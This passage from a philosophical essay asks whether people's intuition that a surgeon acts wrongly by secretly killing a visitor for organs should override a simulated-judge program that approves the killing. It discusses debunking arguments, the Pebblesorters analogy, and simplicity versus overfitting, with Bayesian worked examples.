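But Butterfill also suggests that an unrealistic case might consist entirely of familiar parts, which is a reason to doubt the step. Hardly anyone has stood on a footbridge above a runaway trolley, but most people know what it is like to trust someone, to be used, or to have no good option. There is no easy way to show that a case is like this, because one would have to identify its important parts, show that people have experience of each, and show that combining them adds nothing unfamiliar.

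Comparing morality to language favors intuitions about unrealistic cases. English speakers can all tell that "My dentist's otter refuses to pay its taxes" is grammatical, though none of them has met the sentence before. Linguists could not discover that English speakers are systematically wrong about English, because linguistic theories are about those speakers' judgments. If morality were like this, it would be hard to make sense of the idea of an unfamiliar moral problem. Butterfill thinks that philosophers would still have to change their methods. Linguists increasingly distrust expert judgments about sentences and run controlled experiments instead, and judgments about surgeons would need the same care.

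The conclusion also applies to the program's defenders, because it covers debatable principles as well as cases. Someone who uses it to dismiss the intuition about the surgeon can't then rely on a bare intuition that saving more lives is always better. If the argument works, neither intuitions about cases nor intuitions about debatable principles support the program's approval.

### Replies on behalf of the intuition

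Railton replied to Greene in 2014 that fast processes are flexible and that experience can train them, so an intuition may draw on broad learning and not only on past encounters with the same kind of case. On this view, a person who condemns the surgeon is using what she has learned from years of depending on people who could have hurt her. Butterfill objects that Railton does not discuss the limits of such learning, and that on any view, some cases must be too strange for it to cover.

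The intuition in this case is more than a reflex, because it comes from broad learning. But in people's experience, killing has usually gone together with fear and the risk of discovery. They may have learned to react to that combination, and still react the same way when the story removes part of it.

Greene's theory links deontological judgments to fast processes and utilitarian judgments, such as approval of pushing the man off the footbridge, to slow and careful ones. If careful thought tended to lead people to approve of the surgeon, that would help the program. Kahane (2014) challenges Greene's evidence in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, arguing that researchers have confused utilitarian judgments with counterintuitive ones. Most of their experiments compare an unpopular utilitarian answer with a popular deontological one, so the extra thought behind the utilitarian answer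 may only reflect the effort of overriding a strong intuition.

The confusion is easy to miss because in trolley cases the utilitarian verdict is usually also the counterintuitive one. But Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, a deontological judgment that most people find very counterintuitive. To separate the two factors, Kahane and colleagues asked 18 people for their unreflective verdicts on various cases and counted a verdict as intuitive if at least 13 gave it. They could then use brain scans to compare counterintuitive utilitarian verdicts with counterintuitive deontological ones. Kahane concludes that the deliberation behind counterintuitive verdicts is not distinctively utilitarian.

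He also finds gaps in the other evidence. Greene reported that people took longer to give utilitarian answers, but the result disappeared when researchers used better materials. If utilitarian answers depended on deliberation, a distracting second task should make them rarer, but in a later experiment it only slowed them down. And nearly all the research concerns sacrificial dilemmas, whereas utilitarians also disagree with common opinion about punishment, giving priority to one's own family, and how much people should give to distant strangers.

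None of this refutes the second step of Butterfill's reconstruction, since fast judgments could be unreliable in unfamiliar cases whichever theory they support. But it weakens the further suggestion that the program approves of the surgeon because it has thought harder than we have. In a newer experiment, described in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski asked people to think about reasons for their choices, and this made their judgments more sensitive to moral norms. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, and the dilemmas weren't about secret transplants, but the result is some evidence against the assumption that more reflection gradually removes objections like the one to killing the visitor.

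Harman (2010), in *Is it Reasonable to "Rely on Intuitions" in Ethics?*, rejects the fourth step. She discusses the transplant case without the stipulation of secrecy. People who hear it for the first time often believe at once that the doctor acts wrongly. Harman holds that they already believed this implicitly, or were committed to it by other things they believed, rather than forming a new belief on the basis of how the case seems. An immediate answer may therefore still have support.

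Harman also denies that the case is too far-fetched for anyone to have a justified belief about it. Harman argues that it is simple, contains no science fiction, and resembles something we could come upon in real life and would not find too odd to judge. This seems right about the killing but is less convincing about the perfect secrecy, which we would never come upon. However, a case with a one-in-a-million risk of discovery would work nearly as well.

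Klampfer is much more pessimistic. In *Moral Thought-Experiments, Intuitions, and Heuristics* (2018), he argues that moral intuitions come from heuristics, rules of thumb that are likely to go wrong in the cases philosophers typically invent. He also thinks that imaginary cases have brought hardly any moral controversy closer to resolution. And he asks why we should treat people's responses to these cases differently from their answers to opinion polls. When a pollster asks whether torturing a suspected terrorist can be justified, we take the answers as evidence of what people think, but when a philosopher asks the same question through a ticking bomb story, we are supposed to take them as evidence of whether torture can be justified.

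A poor record of settling disputes proves little by itself, since arguments from general principles have not settled many either. The comparison with polls is harder to dismiss. Harman would answer that a philosopher's premise is that the doctor acts wrongly, not that people think so. She reasons similarly about disagreement. If Anne justifiably believes that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong and then learns that many thoughtful people disagree, Harman holds that the disagreement doesn't undermine Anne's belief and that Anne can conclude the others are mistaken.

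That may be an adequate defense of Anne, but it doesn't help the team much. Someone who feels equally sure that pushing is right could use the same reasoning, so an outsider can't use it to learn which of them is justified. The team is also in the position Klampfer describes. Its evidence about the surgeon really is a poll, so it needs some reason to think that the people it asked are good at judging such cases.

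### What the experiments leave open

Inconsistent answers prove that some people are wrong, but they don't show who. Suppose the team describes the same killing to two groups of 100 people, changing only an irrelevant detail of the wording, and 90 people condemn it in one group but 70 in the other. If the killing is wrong, 40 of the 200 answers are mistaken, and if it isn't, 160 are. The team can infer that at least 40 people are mistaken and that the wording affected some of the answers, but the result doesn't favor either verdict.

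Not every change in judgment is a mistake. Watkins and Laham found that people consider killing one person to save five more acceptable in war than in peacetime. This could be a bias, or people could be right to think that war changes what soldiers may do to one another. Beliefs about the facts can produce the same ambiguity. Shou and colleagues found that people are generally more certain that the five will survive in switch-type stories than in footbridge-type ones. Someone who approves of pulling the switch and condemns the push may be reacting to the push itself, but she may also have recognized that a man's body is unlikely to stop a trolley.

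The same goes for differences between realistic and unrealistic versions of a case. When people judge a secret killing differently from a risky one, they may have been confused by a strange story, or they may have responded correctly to the absence of risk. An experiment can show that the risk affected their answer, but we need a moral view about how much the risk matters to say whether it should have.

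Most of this research also covers a narrow range of cases. Pölzler and Paulo complain that experimenters have concentrated on a small subcategory of moral thought experiments and neglected others, such as imagining what an impartial spectator would approve of. That exercise is an informal version of the team's whole procedure. Findings about trolley cases may not show how well people can do this exercise, or how far we should trust their answers about copied minds.

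### Whether people doubt the secret

The experiments on plausibility varied whether a plan would work, not whether a killing would stay secret. But if students who read that a plan was certain to succeed rated its chances at less than 5 out of 6, some of the people who condemn the surgeon probably don't fully accept that the killing will stay secret. Under Program R, the killing is wrong only once the risk of discovery passes 3%, so a reader who gave everything the same weight as R would still condemn the surgeon if she privately put the risk at 4%. Her verdict would seem to conflict with R's, but only because she assumed a higher risk.

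Asking people how likely discovery is would help, but it would miss doubts they don't notice. The team could also tell each group a different risk of discovery, such as zero, 5% or 50%, and ask how wrong the killing is on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average is 92 in every group, the risk contributes little to the condemnation. If the average falls from 95 at a 50% risk to 40 at zero, the risk contributes a lot, and some of the remaining 40 points may come from readers who don't believe the risk is zero.

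Changing how the story is told might help as well. In the original, readers have to accept a prediction that nobody will find out. The team could instead set the killing eighty years ago and add that everyone involved has since died without telling anyone. The secret is then a fact about the past, which is easier to believe. Readers might still blame the surgeon for the risk he took at the time, so this version should explain why he had good reason to be confident that nobody would find out.

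Doubt about the secret probably doesn't explain the whole reaction. In Kneer and Hannikainen's comparisons, a realistic setting changed responses by at most 22 percentage points. If 95 people in 100 condemned the surgeon and removing their doubts changed the minds of 22, 73 would still condemn him. This is only a rough guide, because redirecting oxygen is very different from killing a visitor and the effects may differ in size.

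People's experience is also more relevant to some parts of the judgment than to others. They know a lot about trusting doctors and about what it means to use a defenseless person, so it is reasonable to give some weight to their conviction that the killing counts heavily against the surgeon. They have never had to decide whether the killing outweighs four lives when nothing else is at stake, which is where they and the program disagree.

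## Whether the simpler principle should win

After these experiments, people's condemnation of the surgeon still counts as evidence, but it could be mistaken. A defender of the program could argue that its verdict should win because it follows from a simple principle, "Save as many lives as you can." Matching people's judgment about the secret transplant would require an extra clause, and if people are sometimes wrong about such cases, adding it may only build their mistake into the principle.

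### Fitting a curve to intuitions

Scientists have a similar problem when they fit a curve to measurements. Suppose a student hangs seven weights from a spring, one at a time, and measures how far it stretches. The seven points lie close to a straight line, but not exactly on it. She could draw the line and accept that it slightly misses most of the points, or she could use a formula with seven adjustable numbers, whose curve passes through every point. That curve will probably predict an eighth measurement worse than the line does, because it bends to follow her measurement errors. Making a principle so detailed that it fits the errors in the data as well as the pattern is called overfitting. But if she had a very accurate ruler and the points still strayed from the line, she should suspect that the spring doesn't stretch evenly.

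In *Why health is not special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) applies this reasoning to ethics, treating moral intuitions as the points and moral principles as the curves. He argues that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the simpler and less context-dependent our principles should be. He thinks this might, but need not, lead to a principle as general as utilitarianism.

In *Minimal Morality*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks what we should believe if we expected our intuitions to contain very large errors. He answers that we should trust only the simplest pattern in them, which is that it is usually good for people to get what they want. For example, someone who drops a pencil and wants it back should pick it up. We would add rules against killing and lying only as we came to trust our intuitions more. Hanson thinks these additions would change little, since people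 usually defend such rules by explaining how they help everyone get other things they want. One reader of the post asked whether picking up a pencil is a moral matter at all. That seems a fair question, because choices with nothing at stake are easy tests of a principle, however many of them it fits.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, credits Hanson with the comparison and develops it with probability theory. A moral theory's prior probability is how plausible it was before anyone consulted intuitions about the cases in question, and its likelihood is how probable those intuitions would be if the theory were true. We compare rival theories by multiplying the two for each. The more error we expect in people's intuitions, the more we should rely on the prior. One contrary intuition would refute a theory if people never made moral mistakes, while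 only the prior would matter if their answers had no connection with the truth.

Relying more on the prior doesn't automatically favor simple theories, because the prior also includes background beliefs and what Beckstead calls basic hunches. Someone whose hunch is that morality is complicated should rely on that hunch more as she loses confidence in her intuitions. In his thesis proposal, *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead put "a high premium on simplicity", but the argument in the finished thesis doesn't depend on it.

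Beckstead concludes that a few counterexamples are not strong evidence against a theory that otherwise does well. A philosopher might object that no theory can be more probable than its least probable implication. Beckstead agrees, but replies that the probability of an implication depends on all the evidence. Suppose an intuition against a theory comes from a process that is right 60% of the time. With no other evidence, the theory could be at most 40% probable. But if the theory fits many other intuitions and no comparable rival does, the intuition against it may well be mistaken.

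Some counterexamples are stronger, such as one Beckstead takes from Parfit. Suppose ten people live in hell, each with a well-being of −100, and ninety more people are added who suffer slightly less, at −90 each. The average rises from −100 to −91, so average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, counts the larger hell as better. Beckstead thinks this is enough reason for someone who hadn't considered such cases to reject the theory. Its supporters never intended that result, they were thinking of quite different cases when they adopted the theory, and people are confident that adding miserable lives is bad.

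The secret transplant has most of these features. The team didn't set out to approve of murder, and it tested the program only on realistic cases. People also have firm opinions about doctors who kill their patients, though none of them has encountered a case in which secrecy was guaranteed. So even by Beckstead's standard, this counterexample deserves more weight than most.

### What has to be simple

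A procedure can have a short specification, such as "return what informed and impartial people would judge after long reflection", and still produce verdicts that can't be summarized briefly. Similarly, "the present king of Norway" is a short description of a man whose opinions might take many volumes to record. The simulated judges have human minds, so their verdicts could be just as complicated. A short specification also doesn't make the verdicts more likely to be right, since "return whatever the king of Norway thinks" is even shorter.

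Hanson and Beckstead compare principles about right and wrong, so their argument helps the program only if a simple principle summarizes its verdicts, including those about strange cases. The team can check this. If the program's verdicts are that killing the visitor is right when it saves five patients but wrong when it saves six, then "save as many lives as you can" doesn't summarize them, and the simplicity of that principle is no evidence for the program.

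The team could also patch the program to return the majority's answer whenever the risk of discovery is below 5%. The patched program would match people's judgment about the surgeon, but only because the team had copied their answer, and it would need a new poll for every new case of this kind. A ban on killing one person to save others also makes the program longer. But the team can test the ban, unlike the patch, because it produces verdicts about cases that nobody has polled, and some of those verdicts could turn out to be wrong.

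The simpler principle doesn't always permit the surgeon's secret transplant. Of the two imaginary programs that judged realistic killings identically, Program K has the shorter formula because it leaves out the risk of discovery, and it counts the secret transplant as wrong. A defender who appeals to simplicity has to show that the simplest principle that does well on the realistic cases permits the transplant.

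### Working out the odds

A calculation can show how much weight simplicity would need. Let S be the principle of saving the most lives. S counts everyone an act affects, including people who die because a scandal has frightened them away from hospitals, so it condemns the realistic version of the killing. Let C be S plus a ban on killing one person as a means of saving others. S and C share the same rules for cases where no lives are at stake. Both match people's judgments in all 200 realistic cases.

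Suppose C takes five more bits to write down than S, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and each extra bit halves a principle's prior probability. S then starts out 2^5, or 32, times as probable as C. The 200 matches don't change these odds, because they are equally likely under both principles.

Now the team learns that people condemn the surgeon in the secret transplant. If C is true, he acts wrongly, and the chance that people would condemn him is, say, 0.9. If S is true, he acts rightly, and people would condemn him only by mistake, with probability e. The odds of S against C are then 32 × e / 0.9.

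| Chance of condemnation if S is true (e) | Odds of S against C |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.36 : 1 |
| 0.028 | 1 : 1 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 17.8 : 1 |

With these priors, a fairly small doubt about the intuition is enough to favor S. Someone who is sure that the surgeon acts wrongly may find this hard to accept, but her confidence doesn't show that e is low, because e is the chance that people would feel this sure even if the killing weren't wrong. They might feel this sure if they learned to condemn killing in a world where it nearly always frightened others, and then an e of 0.2 or 0.5 is not absurd.

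But e also differs from the general error rate of moral judgments. People might get one moral question in five wrong and still almost never agree so firmly in condemning a surgeon who acted rightly. The experiments on order, wording and plausibility don't measure e, because measuring it would require a list of right acts that didn't come from intuitions.

### Errors with a common cause

People's intuitions conflict with S in other cases too. People condemn a judge who secretly arranges the execution of an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill five, and a ship's captain who quietly drowns a healthy passenger so that the drinking water will last for five others. S permits both killings if nothing else is at stake, and C forbids them.

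Suppose e is 0.2 in all three cases. Each condemnation multiplies the odds of S by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If the errors are independent, the three together reduce the odds from 32:1 to 0.35:1, so C comes out nearly three times as probable as S. But a single exaggerated aversion to killing might produce all three judgments, so that anyone who was wrong about the surgeon would also be wrong about the judge and the captain. In that case, the three judgments are only as much evidence as one, and the odds are 7.1:1 in favor of S.

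Beckstead explains the difference with a compass. If its needle wobbles at random around true north, a person can find north by averaging many readings. But suppose someone looked at the needle once and then adjusted the compass to keep pointing roughly that way. Its readings would still be a little better than nothing, but taking a thousand more would add almost no information.

Even a small chance of a common cause greatly affects the odds. If the team thinks it equally likely that one cause lies behind all three judgments and that they are independent, the odds are 4.1:1 for S. S stays ahead unless the team is more than about 92% sure that the errors would be independent. Three separate mistakes would be so unlikely that, if people are mistaken about all three cases, a shared cause is the natural explanation.

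The same discount applies to the number of people who share an intuition. If each person had a 20% chance of wrongly condemning the surgeon and their mistakes were independent, five people condemning him would make C about 58 times as probable as S. That is too much confidence to draw from five answers to a moral question. People inherit similar brains, hear the same stories and pick up opinions from one another, so their mistakes are correlated and the fifth person's answer adds much less than the first person's.

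Beckstead therefore gives much more weight to several different kinds of counterexample than to many versions of one. The team would need cases where S and C still disagree but any mistakes people make would have different sources. Such cases are hard to find. Most people think a mother may save her own child instead of two strangers, and this has nothing to do with an aversion to killing. But it counts equally against S and C, since both imply that she should save the strangers, and it may be a reason to look for a third principle.

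### Overfitting in ethics

The extra clause in C might be overfitting. Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, warns that philosophers often revise their principles to fit one more invented case without asking whether the revision makes the principles worse. Powers uses Kant as an example. One version of Kant's basic principle is that we should treat every person as an end and never merely as a means, with no exception for women. Yet Kant, like many people around him, accepted the "superiority of the husband to the wife". To make the principle fit that judgment, someone would have to add a clause about husbands.

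Powers doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way, but thinks Kant could have noticed that something was wrong even without seeing that such marriages were unjust. The clause would serve only to protect one judgment, and it would lead to further errors, such as approving of unequal incomes and of keeping women out of public life.

This example supports simplicity but not S. The short principle that Kant should have left alone forbids treating people merely as a means, which is very close to the ban in C. Powers also treats it as reasonable for a moral model to fit the verdict that a doctor may not kill one patient to supply organs to five. Powers would let simplicity decide only between models equal in every other relevant respect. If the judgment about the surgeon counts at all, S and C aren't equal, because only C fits it.

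Scientists often detect overfitting by fitting a model to some of their data and checking how well it predicts the rest. Powers doubts that ethics has enough good data for this, or a clear way to choose what to hold back. Holding back fifty of the 200 also wouldn't help the team choose between S and C, because the two agree about every realistic case. And the method can't detect errors that run through all the data. If Kant's neighbors had supplied 100 judgments about marriage, and someone had fitted a principle with the clause about husbands to fifty of them, it would have predicted the other fifty very well.

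Choosing a simple principle doesn't protect against shared errors either. If the first centimeter of the student's ruler is missing, a straight line through her measurements will still be in the wrong place. "Wives must obey their husbands" is a simple principle, and in many societies it would have fitted people's judgments well.

Powers therefore recommends choosing carefully which cases to fit. The best ones come from a simple rule and call for the same kind of evaluation. The standard trolley cases meet this condition because they all offer a chance to harm one person to save several. Some later cases don't obviously meet it. In one by the philosopher Frances Kamm, a tractor is also heading for the five people on the track, and turning the trolley away from them kills someone whose body stops the tractor. Powers suggests that a model of when to harm one person to save many may not need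 revising if it gives a bad answer here. The ordinary transplant case easily meets the condition. Adding perfect secrecy might be a twist like the tractor, or just one more detail of a familiar choice. Powers offers no exact test for when a rule is too complicated.

### Why a simple principle might be more likely true

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely presume that simplicity is a virtue in theories, often without saying so. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) finds the most promising justification in the fact that simple theories are usually compatible with fewer possible observations, so they are better supported when their predictions come true. Suppose a lamp and a computer shut off at the same moment. A power failure is a better explanation than a dead bulb and a separate computer crash, because a power failure would shut both off together,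 whereas the other two events could have happened at different times.

Now suppose the owner leaves both devices on, goes away for six months and finds them off when she returns. A power failure is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to be happening when she returned, and power failures are rare and usually short. The bulb and the computer had six months to fail, so separate failures are now more probable. Huemer sees no reason to favor the power failure just because it is simpler.

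If this is why simplicity matters, the realistic cases give S no advantage over C. S would gain support from a riskier prediction that came true, but the ban in C never changes the verdict in a realistic case, so both principles make the same predictions there. Their predictions differ only in cases like the secret transplant, where people's judgments go against S, so the whole 32:1 advantage has to come from the prior.

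Huemer considers two ways to defend such a prior. The first relies on there being a simplest possible theory but no most complicated one. If a theory can have any number of parts, the probabilities of the different numbers must add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink toward zero. For example, they could halve at each step, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Huemer doesn't think the argument applies to his two examples from metaphysics, because the rival views there don't form an endless series. It applies better to moral principles, since a principle could contain any number of bans. But the probabilities only have to shrink eventually, so they could rise from no bans to four and fall after that, in which case C might start out more probable than S.

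The other defense is that there are far more complicated theories than simple ones, so each complicated theory gets a smaller share of the probability. This works even for someone who expects the truth to be complicated. Suppose she assigns a total probability of 10% to ten simple moral theories and 90% to 9,000 complicated ones, dividing each share equally. Each simple theory then gets 1% and each complicated one 0.01%. She can consistently think that the truth is probably complicated and that any particular simple theory is 100 times as probable as any particular complicated one.

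Yudkowsky claims that human values are complex, meaning that no short formula captures everything people care about. If he is right, S is probably false, but that doesn't make C more probable than S. His claim is a bigger problem for relying on S because the team wants to know whether the surgeon acts wrongly, so it has to add up the probabilities of all the principles that condemn him. If half of the 9,000 complicated theories condemn him, their combined probability is 45%, even though S is much more probable than any one of them.

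The same point applies to the odds of 32:1. Five bits can encode 32 different additions to S, and C is only one of them. Suppose sixteen of the additions produce principles that fit the 200 cases and imply that the surgeon acts wrongly, perhaps because he betrays someone in his care or because the visitor never agreed to any risk. Together they have half the prior probability of S, so the odds start at 2:1 in favor of S. If people would condemn the surgeon with probability 0.9 under any of the sixteen, and e is 0.2, the odds fall to 0.44:1. The team should then conclude that he probably acts wrongly, even though S is still the most probable single principle.

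The number of bits also depends on the language. In a language with a short word for using a person as a means, C might need only two more bits than S. The prior odds would then be 4:1 in favor of S, and at an e of 0.2 they would fall to 0.89:1, slightly in favor of C. In a language without such a word, C might need ten more bits, and the prior odds would be 1,024:1 in favor of S. A theorem limits how much the choice between two general-purpose programming languages can change description lengths, but the limit can easily be hundreds of bits, and here a difference of five is enough to decide the question. There are also other ways to measure simplicity. As Velasco recounts in a review, the philosopher Elliott Sober once proposed that a theory is simpler if it needs less additional information to answer the questions we care about. Sober later rejected the idea that simplicity means the same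 thing in every scientific problem.

### One explanation or several

Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* argues that the argument about risky predictions works in ethics when a single principle explains many separate judgments. Suppose there are ten kinds of act, such as injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness. If each were right or wrong for its own reasons, there would be 1,024 possible patterns, and if all were equally likely, the chance of the one we find would be one in 1,024. Suppose instead that a single feature makes every wrong act wrong, and that there are only five candidates for it, such as causing suffering. Then there are five possible patterns, and the chance of the one we find is one in five. The unified explanation therefore makes our judgments about 200 times as probable as separate reasons would.

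Someone who believes in many separate duties can reply that she never thought all the patterns equally likely, because injuring people and breaking promises each already seemed likely to be wrong. Zhao accepts that the answer depends on how strongly simplicity is evidence of truth, how much we favored complex theories beforehand, and how much we trust our ordinary judgments. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't help much with the surgeon, because it favors unified theories over long lists of duties, and S and C are both much more unified than a long list.

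Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, replies to Huemer that simplicity can count in a theory's favor when philosophers try to make explicit the norms behind a human practice. Lange's main example comes from Quine. People generally stop asking for reasons when they reach either a truth about the meanings of words, such as that bachelors are unmarried, or an obvious fact about the world, such as that there have been black dogs. It would be a remarkable coincidence if two unrelated mechanisms gave both kinds of belief exactly the same power to end demands for justification, and Quine's single explanation avoids that coincidence.

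Lange thinks simplicity has less weight in debates about what makes a scientific explanation explanatory. There are many kinds of explanation, and being explanatory is not a very specific property, so it would be less surprising if these kinds had different sources. Moral wrongness seems closer to this second example. Cruelty, theft, betrayal and negligence have little in common on the surface, and many different things could make an act wrong. The overlap between S and C is also not a coincidence. Both condemn ordinary murders because murders frighten people, and murders frighten people because someone has been killed.

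Lange also argues that a record of finding common explanations can justify looking for another. Leibniz noticed that two formulas from different parts of mathematics had the same form, and mathematicians later found a single reason for both. Moral philosophers have no comparable record of agreed successes, so this argument is harder to use for S.

Some philosophers go further and deny that simplicity is a virtue of moral theories. They judge a theory by whether it is coherent, unifies what we believe, makes predictions and avoids unnecessary claims. On this view, S is no better for being short. It might be better if it explains more of our judgments with fewer assumptions, but the judgment about the surgeon keeps its force until somebody finds a reason to doubt it. This view seems too strict if it means that length can never matter, because a principle with a separate exception for every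 awkward case deserves suspicion. But it deserves suspicion mostly because the exceptions are arbitrary, and the ban in C isn't arbitrary in that way.

### If there is no moral truth to find

One reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias objected that talk of error assumes an objective standard. The student's measurement of the spring can be wrong because the spring has an actual length. If there is no such standard for moral intuitions, a principle that departs from them doesn't correct an error.

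Zhao develops this worry into an argument about who is entitled to prefer simple moral theories. Moral realists, as Zhao uses the term, believe that there are moral truths in a substantial sense, even if those truths depend on human minds. They can argue that simple theories are more likely to match those truths. Anti-realists, some of whom think that moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval, deny that there are any such truths. They can't make this argument, so they need another reason to give up a firm moral judgment for a simpler theory.

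Convenience is one possible reason to prefer S, but people usually make everyday moral judgments quickly and easily, while a utilitarian may have to work out the consequences of dozens of options. Even if S were easier to use than C, that would be an odd reason to give the visitor's family for why killing him was right.

Fairness might be another reason to favor the simpler principle. Shelly Kagan has criticized moral distinctions that no deeper principle explains. A slaveholder might find that his judgments about whom to help depend on skin color, but that wouldn't justify the pattern. By the same reasoning, perhaps we should drop the distinction between killing and letting die unless we can explain why it matters. Zhao replies that most people have a strong intuition that drowning somebody is worse than failing to rescue him, and that it isn't obvious that they are more committed to rejecting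 all unexplained distinctions than to this intuition. Every theory also has to leave some distinction unexplained. A utilitarian, for example, gives no deeper reason why producing the most well-being is morally different from producing less.

Finally, an anti-realist might simply like orderly theories. Zhao doesn't object to this taste, but an anti-realist who condemned a surgeon for refusing to kill one patient to save five would be imposing it on others.

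Some philosophers who think moral claims express attitudes still find ways to talk about moral truth and evidence. They might be able to rescue more of the argument by saying that S is probable given our other moral judgments. Zhao doesn't rule this out but doubts it will work, because it isn't clear that attitudes come in degrees that follow the laws of probability. If I disapprove of murder more than theft, that reflects how bad I think they are, not how confident I am that they are wrong.

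Zhao's argument doesn't automatically apply to the defining reading, on which acts are right because ideal judges would approve of them. If there is a fact about what those judges would approve of, there are moral truths that depend on minds, and people's present intuitions can be wrong about them. Someone who accepts this reading can use probabilities to estimate the ideal judges' verdicts, just as she could estimate what a friend would say after a week's thought.

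But she has less reason to expect a simple answer, because she is asking what human minds would settle on after a long period of learning and reflection. Lange mentions the philosopher Wesley Salmon's observation that in anthropology and sociology, a very simple hypothesis may be implausible because it probably leaves something out. The same caution seems appropriate here, since the judges might come to value one thing above all others, or they might keep separate concerns for life, trust, consent and fairness. Whether idealization would make their values simpler depends on how it works, and the team can't assume the answer when it assigns 32:1 odds to S.

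The program's short specification doesn't help her either, since the acts that ideal judges approve of may have no short summary. For her, the best evidence that the surgeon acts rightly would be a good reason to believe that the judges would approve of him. If the program carries out the idealization correctly, its verdict is such a reason, whether or not it fits a simple principle.

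## Whether a supporting theory should decide

Simplicity is a very general reason to prefer one principle to another, so a defender of the program might do better with a theory about this particular clash. The theory could explain why the program should still be right about cases unlike the 200 on which the team tested it, or why people would condemn the surgeon even if he acted rightly. The second would be a debunking explanation, which explains why people have an intuition without assuming the intuition is true, and gives reason to trust it less. If it succeeds, it removes an objection to the program but doesn't show that the program is right.

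### The Pebblesorters

Yudkowsky imagined a people called the Pebblesorters, who care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. They accept heaps of 7 and 13 and reject heaps of 8 and 9. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters have never heard of prime numbers. They judge a heap by whether it seems right to them, and they argue about the large ones.

Suppose they build a machine to judge heaps, and it agrees with them about every heap from 2 to 120 pebbles. It then rejects a heap of 1,957, which most of them think correct. An elder defends the machine by saying that correctness is obvious, so nothing that intelligent could miss it. But the people who accept the heap are intelligent too. And a different machine might reject only heaps divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, except heaps of exactly those sizes. It would have the same perfect record up to 120,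 but it would accept 1,957. The elder can't tell from the record alone which machine to believe.

A visitor who knows about prime numbers can notice that all the undisputed correct heaps are prime, work out that 1,957 is 19 × 103, and conclude that the machine was right to reject it. She can also show the elder why by laying the pebbles out in 19 rows of 103. He may recognize the same fault in a heap of 8, which makes two rows of four, and a heap of 9, which makes three rows of three. He has never accepted a heap that divides up this way.

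The visitor still needs to know that this machine checks for prime numbers. A clever machine would probably discover primes, since it is hard to imagine anything good at finding patterns missing them. But it could still build heaps of 8 if its programmers had given it some other goal. So she has to look inside the machine or find out how they made it. Even then she will only be fairly sure, although she can define primality in one line. With human morality, we are more like the elder. We have strong opinions and perhaps a machine whose answers match most of them, but no agreed definition of what we are judging.

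### What could play the part of primality

In ethics, the equivalent of primality would be a property that someone could describe without words like "right" and "wrong". It would fit the judgments nobody disputes, and the team could show that the program tracks it.

Total well-being is one candidate. It fits many undisputed judgments once we count fear and other side effects, and it favors the surgeon. A utilitarian can try to argue as the visitor did with her rows of pebbles. Most people think a doctor should give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a little of it rather than to one who needs it all, and the surgeon also saves five instead of one. But an opponent can reply that the surgeon kills someone who was unharmed until the surgeon picked up a knife, and that people condemn such killing in every realistic case. The heap of 1,957 has only one relevant feature, which the elder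 already rejects in other heaps. The surgeon's act has two relevant features, and the undisputed cases count one for the act and the other against it.

Another candidate theory appeals to what people could accept as a rule for living together. It's unclear whether this theory counts against the surgeon. It seems to, because few people would agree to let doctors kill visitors. But the philosopher John Harris imagined a society that chooses organ donors by lottery and kills them, so that as many people as possible live long lives. If everyone is likely to live longer under the lottery, it isn't obvious that they would reject it. The team has to work out what people would accept before it can use this theory to settle the clash.

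If the approval of ideal judges defines what is right, that approval corresponds to primality, and a program that works it out correctly is like a machine that checks for primes. But the surgeon case is a possible counterexample to that definition, so a defender needs some other reason to accept it.

An uncertain theory can still make a difference. Suppose someone, having considered everything including her intuition about the surgeon, is 40% confident that only total well-being matters, in which case he acts rightly. If other things matter too, she thinks there is a 10% chance that he acts rightly. Her overall confidence that he acts rightly should then be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%, most of which comes from the theory.

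### Singer and Greene on violence

The best-known debunking explanations of judgments like this come from the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer and from Joshua Greene. Singer observes that for most of our evolutionary history, people could only hurt one another at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and he thinks we evolved quick emotional responses to such violence. Greene describes something like an alarm in the mind, which responds more strongly when someone causes harm actively, as a means to an end, and by direct personal force. Killing the visitor has all three features, so perhaps people who condemn it are only reacting to the alarm.

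Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, defends the view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure minus pain, but he rejects defending it by dismissing intuitions because evolution explains them. Evolution also explains why we see colors, and that is no reason to distrust our eyes. A utilitarian also can't dismiss every intuition that evolution explains, because she relies on some of them. One is the intuition that pain is bad, which is at least as sudden and emotional as the intuition about killing.

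Singer tries to single out the intuition about violence by asking why it should matter that a killer used a method available a million years ago. As Rosenqvist points out, Singer's view that it doesn't matter is another moral intuition, and many people don't share it. Hitting a man on the head with a club seems worse than shouting at him, even if both give him the same headache.

The objection is good, but it doesn't rule out a better debunking explanation. A defender of the program would have to show that whatever makes people condemn the surgeon would make them do so whether or not he acted wrongly.

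### How far a debunking explanation should move someone

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo treats an intuition like the result of a medical test. The true positive rate is the chance that a person has the intuition if it is correct, and the false positive rate is the chance that she has it if it is mistaken. The false positive rate is the e used earlier to compare S and C.

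Yeo's illustrative numbers can be applied to the surgeon case. Suppose that, before consulting her intuition, Ana thinks it 50% likely that the surgeon acts wrongly. She puts the intuition's true positive rate at 90% and its false positive rate at 10%. If she then has the intuition that he acts wrongly, her confidence that he does should rise to 90%. A debunking explanation she hears afterward could affect either rate.

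| What Ana learns | True positive rate | False positive rate | Confidence that he acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| She could easily have lacked the intuition even if it is correct | 50% | 10% | 83% |
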